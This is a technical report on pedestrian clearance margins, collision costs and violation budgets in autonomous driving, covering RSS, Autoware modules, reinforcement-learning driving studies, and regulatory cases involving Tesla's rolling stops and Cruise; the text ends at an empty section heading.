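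The room a car must leave a pedestrian depends on who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a zebra crossing, the car may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it can drive past at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car is still at a safe distance, the car must brake, because having priority does not remove its duty to avoid a collision. If the person steps out when the car is already closer than that, the car is not responsible under RSS.

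### Pedestrians the car cannot see

RSS starts from the worst case, in which a road user could be hidden behind every obstruction and moving at any speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then exclude behaviour they consider unreasonable, because a car that allowed for everything could never join a main road where a building blocked its view. They let a moving car assume, for example, that a child behind a parked car will not cut in front of it.

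That assumption keeps traffic moving but excludes a familiar kind of accident, in which a child runs out in front of the car. A car could instead drive slowly enough to stop in time. With the earlier settings, a car that might not see the child until 10 metres away could travel at no more than 6.3 metres per second, about 23 kilometres per hour. If it might not see the child until 5 metres away, the limit falls to 3.8 metres per second, about 14 kilometres per hour. A designer who allows higher speeds on a street lined with parked cars accepts some risk to children.

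### What the guarantee depends on

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules. They accept that a single car cannot guarantee this, since others can crash into it. They aim for a car that never causes an accident and that avoids accidents caused by others when it can do so without causing another.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the rule for following distances prevents collisions within the model. It also translated the verified model into code that engineers can test in simulation. The proof covers only motion along the lane, so it does not show how much room a car should leave when passing someone.

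Neither proof can show that real people stay within the assumed limits. If B is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. If B is too small, a vehicle ahead can brake harder than assumed, and the guarantee fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the limits.

The engineering standards body IEEE published IEEE 2846 in 2022 and amended it in 2025. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions that designers must consider about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, describes ways to choose and validate values for those assumptions (IEEE, 2024). IEEE's working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee that the overall system is safe.

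Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE 2846 method to driving data. They defined scenarios, identified which movements mattered for safety, and expressed the reasonably predictable behaviour of other road users as numerical bounds on those movements.

Like the walking speed assumed around factory robots, an assumed limit on pedestrian acceleration leaves some chance that a person will exceed it. If one pedestrian in 10,000 does, a fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day would have about 100 encounters a day that the safety proof does not cover, though few would end in a collision.

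### Human drivers and the same distances

Human drivers often leave less room than a cautious rule would require. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop. They observe that highway drivers commonly follow much more closely than this, though they do not measure how often. They use this observation to argue against requiring every car to allow for a stationary obstacle hidden by the vehicle in front.

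Any measured breach rate would depend on the settings, including the assumed braking rate, b. If a driver is travelling at 10 metres per second with a standing pedestrian 15 metres ahead, setting b to 4 m/s² gives a required distance of 20.4 metres, which puts the driver in breach. Setting b to 8 m/s² reduces the requirement to 12.8 metres, and the same driver complies. A company could therefore choose b to make human drivers look reckless or its own cars look careful.

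### Autoware's soft and hard margins

RSS leaves the final numbers to regulators, but Autoware needs default values to run. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* plans a path around stopped people and vehicles. For pedestrians, it uses a hard margin of 0.5 metres and a soft margin of 0.7 metres, and the car tries to leave their sum, 1.2 metres.

The car measures these margins from a rectangle around the pedestrian that extends 0.5 metres beyond their detected outline to allow for errors in the detected position. The clearance from that outline is therefore about 1.7 metres with the full soft margin and 1.0 metre without it.

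If the full soft margin does not fit, the car reduces it as far as necessary, down to zero. Suppose a pedestrian occupies the outer 0.5 metres of a lane and a 1.8-metre-wide car must stay in that lane. Autoware also keeps the car 0.3 metres from the edge of the space it may use. In a 4-metre-wide lane, the car would pass with a soft margin of 0.4 metres. In a 3.6-metre-wide lane, the hard margin would just fit, with no soft margin.

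By default, the car also uses a smaller soft margin when it has too little distance left to move over fully, for instance because it detected the person late. It does not first slow down to check whether a wider pass is possible. The rule doesn't limit how often or for how long the car may use a reduced margin, so the soft margin is a preference with no violation budget.

If the hard margin doesn't fit, as with a 2-metre-wide car in the 3.6-metre lane, the avoidance module neither plans a path around the pedestrian nor inserts a stop. Autoware relies on a separate obstacle-stop feature to prevent a collision. According to Autoware, the current obstacle-stop module stops the car for objects closer to its path than a set lateral distance. The hard margin is therefore a zero-violation rule only for planned passes, and the pedestrian's safety in the narrow lane depends on how the obstacle-stop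 module is set up.

Autoware's *Road User Stop*, an optional module that stops the car for people on or near the road, has a default stopping margin of 5 metres and a minimum of 3 metres. It limits braking to 2.5 m/s². Using that limit in the RSS formula would raise the required distance at 10 m/s from 20.4 to about 29.5 metres, before adding the stopping margin.

The margins also depend on how the software classifies an object. For an object of unknown type, the hard margin is −0.2 metres and the rectangle adds only 0.1 metres. With no soft margin, a planned path could overlap the object's detected outline by 0.1 metres. This probably helps the car get past bushes and sensor noise, but a pedestrian the software fails to recognise gets over a metre less clearance than one it recognises.

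Autoware's documentation treats the soft margin as something to tune until the car can get through. One example, for a small vehicle that may not use the opposite lane, reduces the soft margin for parked or stopped cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres because the avoidance path may otherwise not fit. This is reasonable for a parked car, but if the margin for pedestrians were tuned the same way, the width of the street would determine how much room they get.

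These margins are meant for stationary pedestrians. The module counts a pedestrian as moving only after they have moved faster than 1 metre per second for more than a second, so it treats someone strolling at 0.8 metres per second as stationary. Autoware's *Avoidance module for dynamic objects* handles moving pedestrians, but its developers describe it as still under development.

### Linking clearance to speed

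The avoidance margins are the same at every speed. Autoware's *Obstacle Slow Down* provides the missing link by setting the car's speed according to its distance from the person:

v = v_min + (v_max − v_min) × (l − l_min)/(l_max − l_min)

Here l is the lateral distance between the person and the car's path, and the designer chooses the two speeds and the two distances. If the car may travel at 2 metres per second with 0.5 metres of clearance and at 8 metres per second with 1.5 metres, it may travel at 5 metres per second with 1 metre. The designer can use different values for pedestrians and vehicles, for people on the left and right, and for people standing or moving.

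The module also limits how sharply the car brakes to reach the chosen speed. If slowing down in time would require harder braking, the software raises the target speed. A car that detects a pedestrian late may therefore pass faster than the formula gives. It may also pass closer, because the avoidance module shortens its soft margin in the same circumstances.

### Legal passing distances

Under the UK Highway Code, drivers should leave at least 2 metres and keep to a low speed when passing people walking in the road. They should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles an hour, and more at higher speeds. These distances are advisory, so a driver who leaves less does not automatically commit an offence, but a court can take the breach into account.

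| Rule | Clearance beside a standing pedestrian | Effect of the car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with the example settings | 0.5 m | None |
| Autoware, hard margin only | about 1.0 m | Set by a separate module |
| Autoware, full soft margin | about 1.7 m | Set by a separate module |
| UK Highway Code | at least 2.0 m | Low speed required |

Even Autoware's full margin falls about 0.3 metres short of the Highway Code's 2 metres. A British operator could fix this by raising the soft margin to 1.0 metre, but the car would still shrink it on narrow streets. To make 2 metres a firm minimum, the operator would have to raise the hard margin to 1.5 metres. In the 3.6-metre lane, the 1.8-metre car would then cross the centre line by 0.7 metres, so it would have to wait for a gap in oncoming traffic, as a human driver should under the Code.

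### Four costs for the same two passes

Once a designer has chosen the buffer, the cost function determines which intrusions matter most. Suppose the buffer is 2 metres and two cars, each 4 metres long, pass a standing pedestrian. The first passes 0.5 metres away at 2 metres per second, and the second passes 1.5 metres away at 10 metres per second. If the software records a cost ten times a second, and only while the car is directly alongside, it records 20 costs for the slow pass and 4 for the fast one.

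| Cost | Slow pass, one step | Fast pass, one step | Slow pass, total | Fast pass, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Depth of intrusion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 2 |
| Depth × speed | 3 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Depth × speed² | 6 | 50 | 120 | 200 |

The indicator has the same value at each step of both passes, but its total is five times as high for the slow pass because that pass lasts longer. Training on that total would encourage the policy to drive past people faster. Depth of intrusion has the same fault, and the difference between its totals is even larger.

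Weighting depth by speed gives the fast pass a higher cost at each step, as the designer presumably intends, but the slow pass still has the higher total. A car that goes twice as fast has twice the cost per step but is beside the pedestrian for half as many steps, so speed cancels out of the sum. To make speed count in an expected-total budget, the designer can square it, as in the table, or count only the worst step of each pass. Squaring also makes physical sense, because an impact at 10 metres per second has 25 times the energy of one at 2.

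Time to collision is the time until contact if the car and the pedestrian both keep their current speed and direction. Neither car is on a collision course with the pedestrian, so this measure assigns zero cost to both passes. It becomes useful only if the designer assumes the pedestrian might step into the car's path.

Suppose a pedestrian starts walking at 1.4 metres per second toward the path of a car 12 metres away. A slow car that would take 6 seconds to arrive can stop in about 1.5 metres. A fast car would arrive in 1.2 seconds, just after the pedestrian reached its path, and needs about 17.5 metres to stop even if it doesn't accelerate first. If the cost is the number of seconds by which the arrival time falls short of 2 seconds, it is 0 for the slow car and 0.8 for the fast one.

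The slow pass still carries some risk. If the pedestrian stepped out when the car was only a metre away, the car could not stop in time, although it would hit them at about walking speed. If the aim is to prevent serious injury, the fast pass is worse, and the designer should use the squared cost or the version of time to collision that allows for a step. If the aim is to avoid frightening or brushing against people, depth is a reasonable choice, provided the designer counts it once per pass.

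Autoware's hard margin would rule out the slow pass, which comes within 1.0 metre, but permit the fast one, so a designer who checked only the margins would miss the more dangerous pass. The example settings of Autoware's slow-down module would permit the slow pass and limit the fast one to 8 metres per second.

### Crosswalks

At a crosswalk, the pedestrian's path crosses the car's, so clearance to the side matters less than who arrives first. Autoware's *Crosswalk* compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths cross. In its example settings, the car continues if it will arrive more than 4 seconds before the pedestrian or more than 13 seconds after. Otherwise, it plans to stop.

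A car 3 seconds from the crossing point would therefore go first only if the pedestrian were more than 7 seconds away, or about 10 metres at walking speed. The 13-second setting is very cautious. The software plans a stop even for a pedestrian who arrives 10 seconds before the car and will usually have left the lane long before the car gets there.

The module yields only if the pedestrian signal is green or unknown. It does not yield to someone who crosses on red, whereas RSS would require the car to brake if it had a safe distance. Road User Stop does not cover this case by default because it excludes people within a metre of a crosswalk, so the pedestrian's protection depends on the obstacle-stop module.

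A designer can also let the car cancel a stop and continue if it could stop before the crosswalk only by braking harder than a set limit. This avoids violent braking, but it means the car doesn't stop in the cases where the pedestrian is closest.

Autoware is more cautious than RSS about hidden pedestrians. It can slow down when something blocks its view of the crosswalk and stop beside parked vehicles that might conceal someone. The designer sets an assumed speed for the hidden person, and the software searches for blocked areas within the distance that person could cover before the car arrives. If the assumed speed is 1 metre per second and the car is 4 seconds away, the software searches within 4 metres of the car's path.

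### Cars that stop too often

A buffer can also be too large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues required their rules to be useful as well as safe, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic. RSS can still bring a car to a standstill in a crowd. With the earlier settings, a stopped car must stay stopped while anyone is standing within about 0.9 metres in front of it, and in a busy shopping street somebody may always be that close. That distance is the pedestrian's 0.5 metres plus the 0.375 metres the car might cover if it accelerated at 2 m/s² for half a second and then braked.

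The designer can reduce this distance, without making more optimistic assumptions about pedestrians, by limiting the car's acceleration near crowds. With a limit of 0.5 m/s², the car covers only about 0.07 metres before it stops, and the required gap falls to under 0.6 metres. Moving this slowly gives people time to move aside, but it can't guarantee that they will.

Autoware uses time limits to end such standoffs. If someone stands near a crosswalk but apparently doesn't mean to cross, the car waits for a set time and then drives on. In Autoware's *Driving through a crosswalk* walk-through, the car stops once for anyone on a crosswalk without traffic lights, waits a few seconds, and continues if its path is clear. It does not stop again for that crosswalk, which prevents endless yielding. But if a person hesitates and then steps forward as the car moves off, another module has to stop the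 car.

False detections can make a car stop suddenly. According to Autoware's crosswalk documentation, the software sometimes mistakes a tree or pole for a pedestrian, or loses track of someone in a crowd and then registers a new person in the same place. Designers can make it ignore stationary people who newly appear at crosswalks with traffic lights, but it will then also ignore a real pedestrian whom the sensors have only just detected. A gentler remedy is to drive more slowly where people are likely to be. Autoware's map format lets engineers set a maximum speed for a crosswalk that applies even when nobody is near it.

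A cost based only on the buffer does not discourage any of this, because a car that never moves or that brakes for a pole has no intrusions. The reward for progress is meant to balance this cost, but it reflects only the few seconds lost and not the danger to the car behind. RSS accounts for that danger by forbidding a car to brake harder than the limit that following drivers rely on. A designer who trains a driving policy on buffer costs could add a second cost, with its own budget, for hard braking when no pedestrian is present, so that reducing intrusions does not lead to more rear-end collisions.

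## Collision costs and thresholds in learned driving policies

Engineers wrote Autoware's rules for pedestrian margins by hand. A policy that learns to drive by trial and error needs a cost function instead, and recent studies have mostly based it on collisions with other vehicles. The studies differ in how early the cost begins, and their cost limits rarely correspond to a number of crashes.

### Charging for crashes or for closeness

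The simplest cost function penalizes only failures. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies in the MetaDrive simulator on real traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. Hitting a vehicle or pedestrian has a cost of 2, as does leaving the road, but missing a pedestrian by a centimetre has no cost.

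A collision cost is hard to dispute, but it comes late. If a car pulls out in front of a truck three seconds before impact, then at ten steps a second the cost arrives 30 steps after the mistake, and the algorithm needs many crashes to learn which action caused them. Crashes also become scarce as the policy improves, as violations did in Safety Gym under a limit of zero. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* that safety signals can become sparse in this way just when a policy is close to meeting its limit.

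Penalizing closeness as well as collisions gives the algorithm far more to learn from. Li and colleagues trained cars to cross junctions without traffic lights in Highway-Env, a simpler simulator. Their reward subtracts 50 for a collision and a smaller amount for every step within 2 metres of another vehicle. The smaller penalty is 1 at a distance of 1 metre and 3 at contact. The policy acts ten times a second, so a car that waits 1 metre from another for five seconds, as is normal on a narrow street, loses 50 points before discounting, as much as for a collision.

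One way to avoid penalising ordinary traffic is to take account of whether the gap is closing. Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, a paper first presented at a 2023 conference, did this for simulated highway driving with a danger score:

φ = (σ + d_min)ⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ

Here d is the distance to the other vehicle, ḋ is the rate at which it changes (negative when the gap is closing), d_min is the minimum distance, and σ, n and k are settings. A positive score means danger. If n is 2, σ + d_min is 10 metres and k is 5, then at a distance of 12 metres the score is −24 when the gap closes at 4 metres per second and +6 when it closes at 10. When the vehicles are in different lanes, the formula leaves out their relative speed along the road, so overtaking does not count as closing in.

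The cost depends on how this score changes. A car in danger incurs no positive cost if it reduces the score by at least a set amount at each step, much as RSS accepts a short distance while the car is braking properly. In a clearly safe state the cost is −0.1, which acts as a credit. Fischer and colleagues capped the credit at that value to keep the policy from becoming highly conservative. One drawback is that ten safe steps cancel a cost of 1 in an undiscounted total.

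### Charging for predicted collisions

Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, charge for collisions that have not happened yet. At each step, their software predicts the paths of the car and the vehicles around it, enlarges every vehicle's outline by 20% to 50% to allow for prediction errors, and checks for overlaps. Each overlap adds

C_init × (v/v_base) × e^(−wβ)

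where C_init is a base charge, v is the car's speed, v_base is a reference speed, β is the enlargement factor and w is a weight. A car travelling twice as fast incurs twice the charge, and an overlap between more enlarged outlines counts for less.

The software then divides the total by the number of surrounding vehicles. This keeps costs on a similar scale in light and heavy traffic, but it means a predicted collision with one car contributes only a fifth as much when ten vehicles are nearby as when two are, even though the crash would be just as bad.

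Leng and colleagues tested their method, ARSAC, in Highway-Env at a junction without traffic lights, where the car had to turn left, go straight or turn right. ARSAC predicts the future cost of each action. If the prediction exceeds 0.05, ARSAC adjusts the action in up to 50 small steps until the prediction falls below that threshold. They compared it with CPO, a Lagrangian version of the common learning algorithm SAC, and versions of SAC and PPO whose reward included a penalty for coming within half a metre of another vehicle. The table shows averages across the three manoeuvres.

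| Method | Collided | Arrived safely | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.9% | 73.9% | 0.1% |
| PPO with proximity penalty | 20.9% | 78.9% | 0.3% |
| SAC with proximity penalty | 13.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 12.6% | 85.7% | 1.7% |
| ARSAC | 1.6% | 97.9% | 0.5% |

The new cost and correction explain only part of ARSAC's advantage. ARSAC also had a better neural network for tracking surrounding vehicles, which prevented more collisions in this experiment than the cost and correction did. Plain SAC collided in 15.2% of episodes. The cost and correction alone reduced this to 7.6%, and the better network alone reduced it to 4.3%.

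### Warning the policy without changing the cost

A designer can also keep a cost that covers only crashes and give the policy an early warning as an extra input. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested this idea, which comes from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. After each training run, the software labels every state with the number of steps left before the next violation, up to 60. If a car crashes at step 100, the state at step 90 gets the label 10, and the state at step 20 gets the maximum of 60. A second network learns to predict these labels in bins of two steps, and the policy receives the predicted probability of each bin along with the sensor readings.

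They trained five constrained algorithms with and without the warning and tested each on 1,000 scenes per dataset. The table shows the average cost per scene and the share of scenes in which the car reached its destination, without the warning and then with it.

| Algorithm | Waymo cost | Waymo arrivals | nuPlan cost | nuPlan arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
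| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

Only P3O improved on both measures in both datasets. OnCRPO became safer on the Waymo scenes, but on nuPlan its cost more than doubled and it arrived less often. Keswani and Bhattacharyya report that many of the differences are statistically significant, but their tests compare scenes and so provide little evidence about whether another training run would give the same result.

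The average cost is also not a count of crashes. CPO's cost of 2.00 on the Waymo scenes equals an average of one charge per scene, but the car reached its destination in 88% of scenes. The standard deviation was 6.38, so a minority of scenes with repeated charges probably produced much of the total.

The warning's benefit was clearer when the sensors were unreliable. A small amount of random noise in the distance readings raised CPO's average cost from about 2 to over 10. With the warning, the average cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested.

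### Costs that change with the situation

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object to any cost that depends only on the current state, such as distance and speed. A car approaching a junction may be about to go straight on or to turn across the learning car's path. A fixed formula gives both cases the same cost if the distance and speed are the same, although the danger differs. They argue that a policy trained with such a cost becomes tied to its training scenes and reacts badly in others.

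Their alternative simulates several possible futures for each action and calculates a "fear" signal:

fear = β × collision risk + (1 − β) × uncertainty

Suppose β is 0.5, so that risk and uncertainty are weighted equally. If the other car is clearly going straight, the risk might be 0.01 and the uncertainty 0.05, which gives 0.03. If the car may turn, the risk might be 0.2 and the uncertainty 0.3, which gives 0.25. The software combines this signal with a conventional estimate of future cost and limits the result.

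When the signal is high, an emergency policy takes over and brakes at least as hard as needed to keep the minimum gap to the most threatening vehicle. If that vehicle is 8 metres away and closing at 6 metres per second, and the minimum gap is 2 metres, the required braking is 6²/(2 × (8 − 2)), or 3 m/s².

Rong and colleagues tested Brain-SAD in the traffic simulator SUMO, at junctions without traffic lights. With the emergency policy switched off, removing the fear cost from the main policy reduced the number of collision-free episodes from 440 to 435 out of 450 in the simpler of two scenes, and from 438 to 421 in the busier one. The full system, with the emergency policy on, had 439 collision-free episodes in the busier scene, only one more than the main policy alone with its fear cost.

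At the most complex junction, Brain-SAD avoided collisions in 97.1% of episodes, compared with 93.5% for FNI-RL, whose fear cost depends only on the current state. But the best of the 13 other methods reached 96.7%, or about two more collisions than Brain-SAD per 450 episodes. The results come from training rounds of 150 episodes, and only about four episodes per round failed, even with early training included. The scenes may therefore have been too easy to reveal differences among the best methods.

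The experiments don't establish that fixed costs transfer badly. Rong and colleagues ran a route of six junctions with varying traffic, where Brain-SAD succeeded in 94.0% of episodes and FNI-RL in 92.2%, but both methods had trained on that route. Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested transfer more directly by moving policies between datasets without retraining. A TRPO-PID policy trained on Waymo scenes had an average cost of 1.15 on those scenes and 9.70 on nuPlan, while a version trained on nuPlan averaged 2.49 there. Their cost counts only crashes and road departures, which are failures in any traffic. The policy had learned behavior that did not suit the new scenes, and a better cost function would not necessarily have prevented that.

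A learned cost also makes the budget harder to interpret. As the prediction models improve, the cost of the same action in the same traffic can change, which makes a fixed limit stricter or looser. If the models wrongly predict with high confidence that a situation is safe, both parts of the fear signal are low and the limit provides little protection.

How safe Brain-SAD appears depends on the measure. In the busier scene it had the highest success rate of all 15 methods, but its median time to collision was 1.0 second, compared with 1.7 seconds for the competing method Hybrid-Driving. Rong and colleagues describe Brain-SAD's driving as somewhat aggressive. Hybrid-Driving had only two more collisions in 450 episodes, so a designer who penalizes short times to collision might prefer it, although counting only collisions would favor Brain-SAD.

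### CaRL's reward without a budget

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate cost and its limit. The policy earns reward for completing its route, and an infraction either ends the episode or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. If a route is worth 100 points, a car that covers 1% of it earns 1 point, or 0.5 if it commits an infraction with a factor of 0.5 while doing so. The researchers chose this design because PPO failed to optimise a more complicated sum of rewards when trained with larger batches.

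If a crash ends the episode, the policy loses more reward by crashing early in the route than near the end. At one point per percent of the route, a car that crashes after 30% loses 70 points, while one that crashes after 95% loses 5. If lost reward were the only penalty, the policy would have less reason to be careful as it approached its destination, although a pedestrian there is just as vulnerable. A fixed extra penalty for crashing would reduce the relative difference.

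CaRL scored 91.3 on a standard nuPlan test with replayed traffic and 90.6 with traffic that reacts to the car. These scores combine progress with infractions, so they can't be converted into a collision rate. As with the termination rule on Solo-12, a designer who uses this method has to train the policy and then measure how often it crashes.

### Thresholds, collisions and cars that freeze

Studies that do set a threshold give little guidance on what it achieves. Keswani and Bhattacharyya do not state their threshold, so readers cannot tell whether an average cost of 2.00 met it. Leng and colleagues set a threshold of 0.05 on predicted discounted future cost. That cost depends on the base charge and the number of nearby vehicles, so the threshold does not mean a 5% chance of collision. Under the same threshold, CPO collided in 25.9% of episodes, SAC-Lagrangian in 12.6% and ARSAC in 1.6%.

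Stricter safety measures can also prevent collisions but leave the car standing still. Li and colleagues recorded both outcomes at their junctions. In the table, Recovery RL switches to a backup policy when the predicted risk is too high, and USL adjusts unsafe actions before the car takes them. RUDC-T is one version of Li and colleagues' method.

| Method | Collision or rule violation | Ran out of time | Success |
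|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (no constraint) | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% |
| Lagrangian | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% |
| Recovery RL | 15.0% | 42.0% | 43.0% |
| USL | 11.5% | 0.0% | 88.5% |
| RUDC-T | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% |

Compared with unconstrained SAC, the Lagrangian method had 8.7 percentage points fewer violations but 9.6 points more timeouts, so it completed no more crossings. It may still be preferable, since a stationary car usually does less harm than a crash. Recovery RL froze in 42% of episodes and still had more violations than the Lagrangian method. RUDC-T did better on both counts, partly because its safety filter adjusts its strictness to the policy's uncertainty. The filter loosens when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile of its usual range and tightens more steeply above the 97.5th.

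These comparisons change the algorithm but not the threshold, so they don't show how many collisions a tighter threshold would prevent or how much it would reduce progress. To find out, a team would have to train one algorithm at several thresholds and record collisions, timeouts and speed at each. The tests would also need to be large. ARSAC's collision rate of 1.6% when going straight is eight crashes in 500 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.7% to 3.1%. With tests of that size, chance could easily hide the effect of halving the threshold.

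### From episodes to miles

A collision allowance that sounds strict in a simulator can be very high on a road. Suppose a team permits 0.01 collisions per episode and each episode covers 200 metres. That allows one collision every 20 kilometres, or about 80,000 per million miles.

The best published policies have collision rates in the same range. ARSAC averaged 8.37 metres per second in episodes of at most 25 seconds, so it covered no more than about 210 metres per episode. Its average collision rate of 1.6% per episode is therefore at least 120,000 collisions per million miles driven through such junctions.

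Robotaxis operated by Waymo, an Alphabet company, had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles in driving up to October 2023, according to *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. The simulated allowance is about 38,000 times higher. Waymo's cars have since driven many times the 7.1 million miles studied, and their current crash rate may differ, but even if it were ten times higher, the simulated allowance would still be several thousand times greater.

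The two figures count different events. A police-reported rate leaves out minor contacts that nobody reports, but it includes crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi. Leng and colleagues count any contact with another vehicle as a collision, as well as leaving the road. Their episodes consist entirely of difficult junctions, whereas much of real driving is uneventful. If a car crossed four such junctions per mile, a 1.6% collision rate at each would still mean 64,000 collisions per million miles.

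The simulator can also register failures that probably never happened. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed the recorded human driving, the simulator flagged road departures in about 2% of the Waymo scenes. With an average track length of 130 metres, that would be roughly 250,000 departures per million miles. Inaccurate map boundaries or vehicle outlines are a more likely explanation than real departures. A budget of zero in this simulator would therefore reject some of the human driving used as an upper bound on performance.

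Even with a perfect simulator, these tests are too small to establish a road-level crash rate. A rate of 2.1 per million miles is one crash in about 3.8 million episodes of 200 metres. To show with 95% confidence that a policy does at least that well, a team would need about 11.5 million episodes without a crash, and the studies here tested 500 or 1,000 at a time. A policy that safe would also have only about a 0.3% chance of a collision in the 10,000 episodes that Leng and colleagues used for each training run. A cost that covers only crashes would then almost always be zero and give the policy nothing to learn from, so a designer aiming for road-level safety has to penalise something that happens before a crash, such as closeness or predicted collisions.

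A violation budget in simulation is useful for comparing policies on the same scenes, and a policy that crashes in 1% of them is not ready for the road. Meeting the budget is much weaker evidence that a policy is ready, because the violation rate depends on the traffic the designers chose. RUDC-T's violation rate rose from 4.5% to 7.9% when Li and colleagues switched from mixed manoeuvres to left turns in traffic that was 50% denser. Before using a simulated rate to predict crashes per mile, a company would have to show how often each kind of scene occurs on its routes and check the simulator's predictions against crashes and near misses from its own vehicles.

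## Built-in tolerances and regulators at Tesla, Cruise and Waymo

Once a company's cars are on public roads, a regulator can reject the tolerances its engineers chose. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects but does not approve driving software in advance. Manufacturers must recall vehicles whose defects pose an unreasonable risk to safety. For driving software, a recall usually means a remote software update.

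### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Beta) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2020, Tesla added a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction where every driver has to stop, without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla gave the function's speed ceiling as 5.6 miles an hour (2.5 metres per second) and listed seven conditions for using it:

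- The function was on in the system's settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
- The car detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- The car detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
- Visibility was sufficient as the car approached.
- Every road entering the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

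If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla's engineers had deliberately allowed the car to break the traffic rule when nobody seemed to be nearby.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said "there were no safety issues" with the function, according to Insurance Journal (2022). He said the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only if it had a clear view with no cars or pedestrians. At that speed, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 0.5 metres. However, the software allowed speeds of up to 5.6 miles an hour, at which the same car needs about 2 metres to stop and has almost eight times the kinetic energy.

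The conditions also depended on what the car detected. If the sensors missed a pedestrian, the software would treat the junction as empty and keep rolling. If each of the 53,822 recalled cars had used the function twice a day, and the sensors had missed someone nearby on one pass in 100,000, the fleet would have had about one such miss a day. A full stop gives the software more time to detect the person.

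Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its settings. It decided on a recall on 20 January and filed the recall report on 27 January. NHTSA objected that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths connected with the function. The report does not compare Tesla's cars with human drivers, who also roll through stop signs.

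Tesla cut the designed allowance for rolling stops to zero by removing the function in an update due in early February 2022, although it could have proposed a lower speed ceiling or stricter conditions. Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that later versions would not contain the function either.

This did not guarantee that the cars would stop. A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the same driving system because it could behave unsafely around junctions. One of the regulator's examples was again a failure to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023).

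### Cruise and "appropriate caution" near pedestrians

It is harder to judge whether a car has come too close to someone than whether it has stopped. On 16 October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, were failing to exercise "appropriate caution" around pedestrians in the road. According to NHTSA's *Autonomous Driving System* (2023), the cars had reportedly encroached on people who were in the road or entering it, including at crosswalks. The initial evidence was two crashes that injured pedestrians and two videos on public websites.

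NHTSA did not define appropriate caution as a distance. Its questions to Cruise, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023), instead defined a "conflict", which could be any of three things:

- contact, or a car leaving the road
- a situation in which somebody took evasive action, or seemed to need to
- a hazardous near miss, including one that only the people involved perceived as such.

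A fast pass could therefore count as a conflict even if a slower, closer pass did not. For every incident, NHTSA asked for the smallest distance to a pedestrian, the car's speed at that moment, and whether the pedestrian was in a crosswalk. It also asked for the thresholds of Cruise's own safety measures, and for the company's mileage by month and city, which investigators could use to calculate how often conflicts occurred.

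After a crash involving a pedestrian on 2 October 2023, California regulators called Cruise's cars a danger to public safety and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide, Newsday reported. On 7 November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after some collisions, a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, even if a pedestrian was lying in its path. Cruise said that with the new software, the car would have remained stationary after the 2 October crash.

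NHTSA closed the investigation on 14 January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. Its *Automated Driving System* (2025) reports that Cruise had identified 1,113 conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. Because NHTSA closed the case on those grounds, it never ruled on how close a car could come to a pedestrian or how many conflicts a fleet could have. The recall did not settle either question, because it concerned what a car did after a collision.

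### Cruise's unnecessary braking

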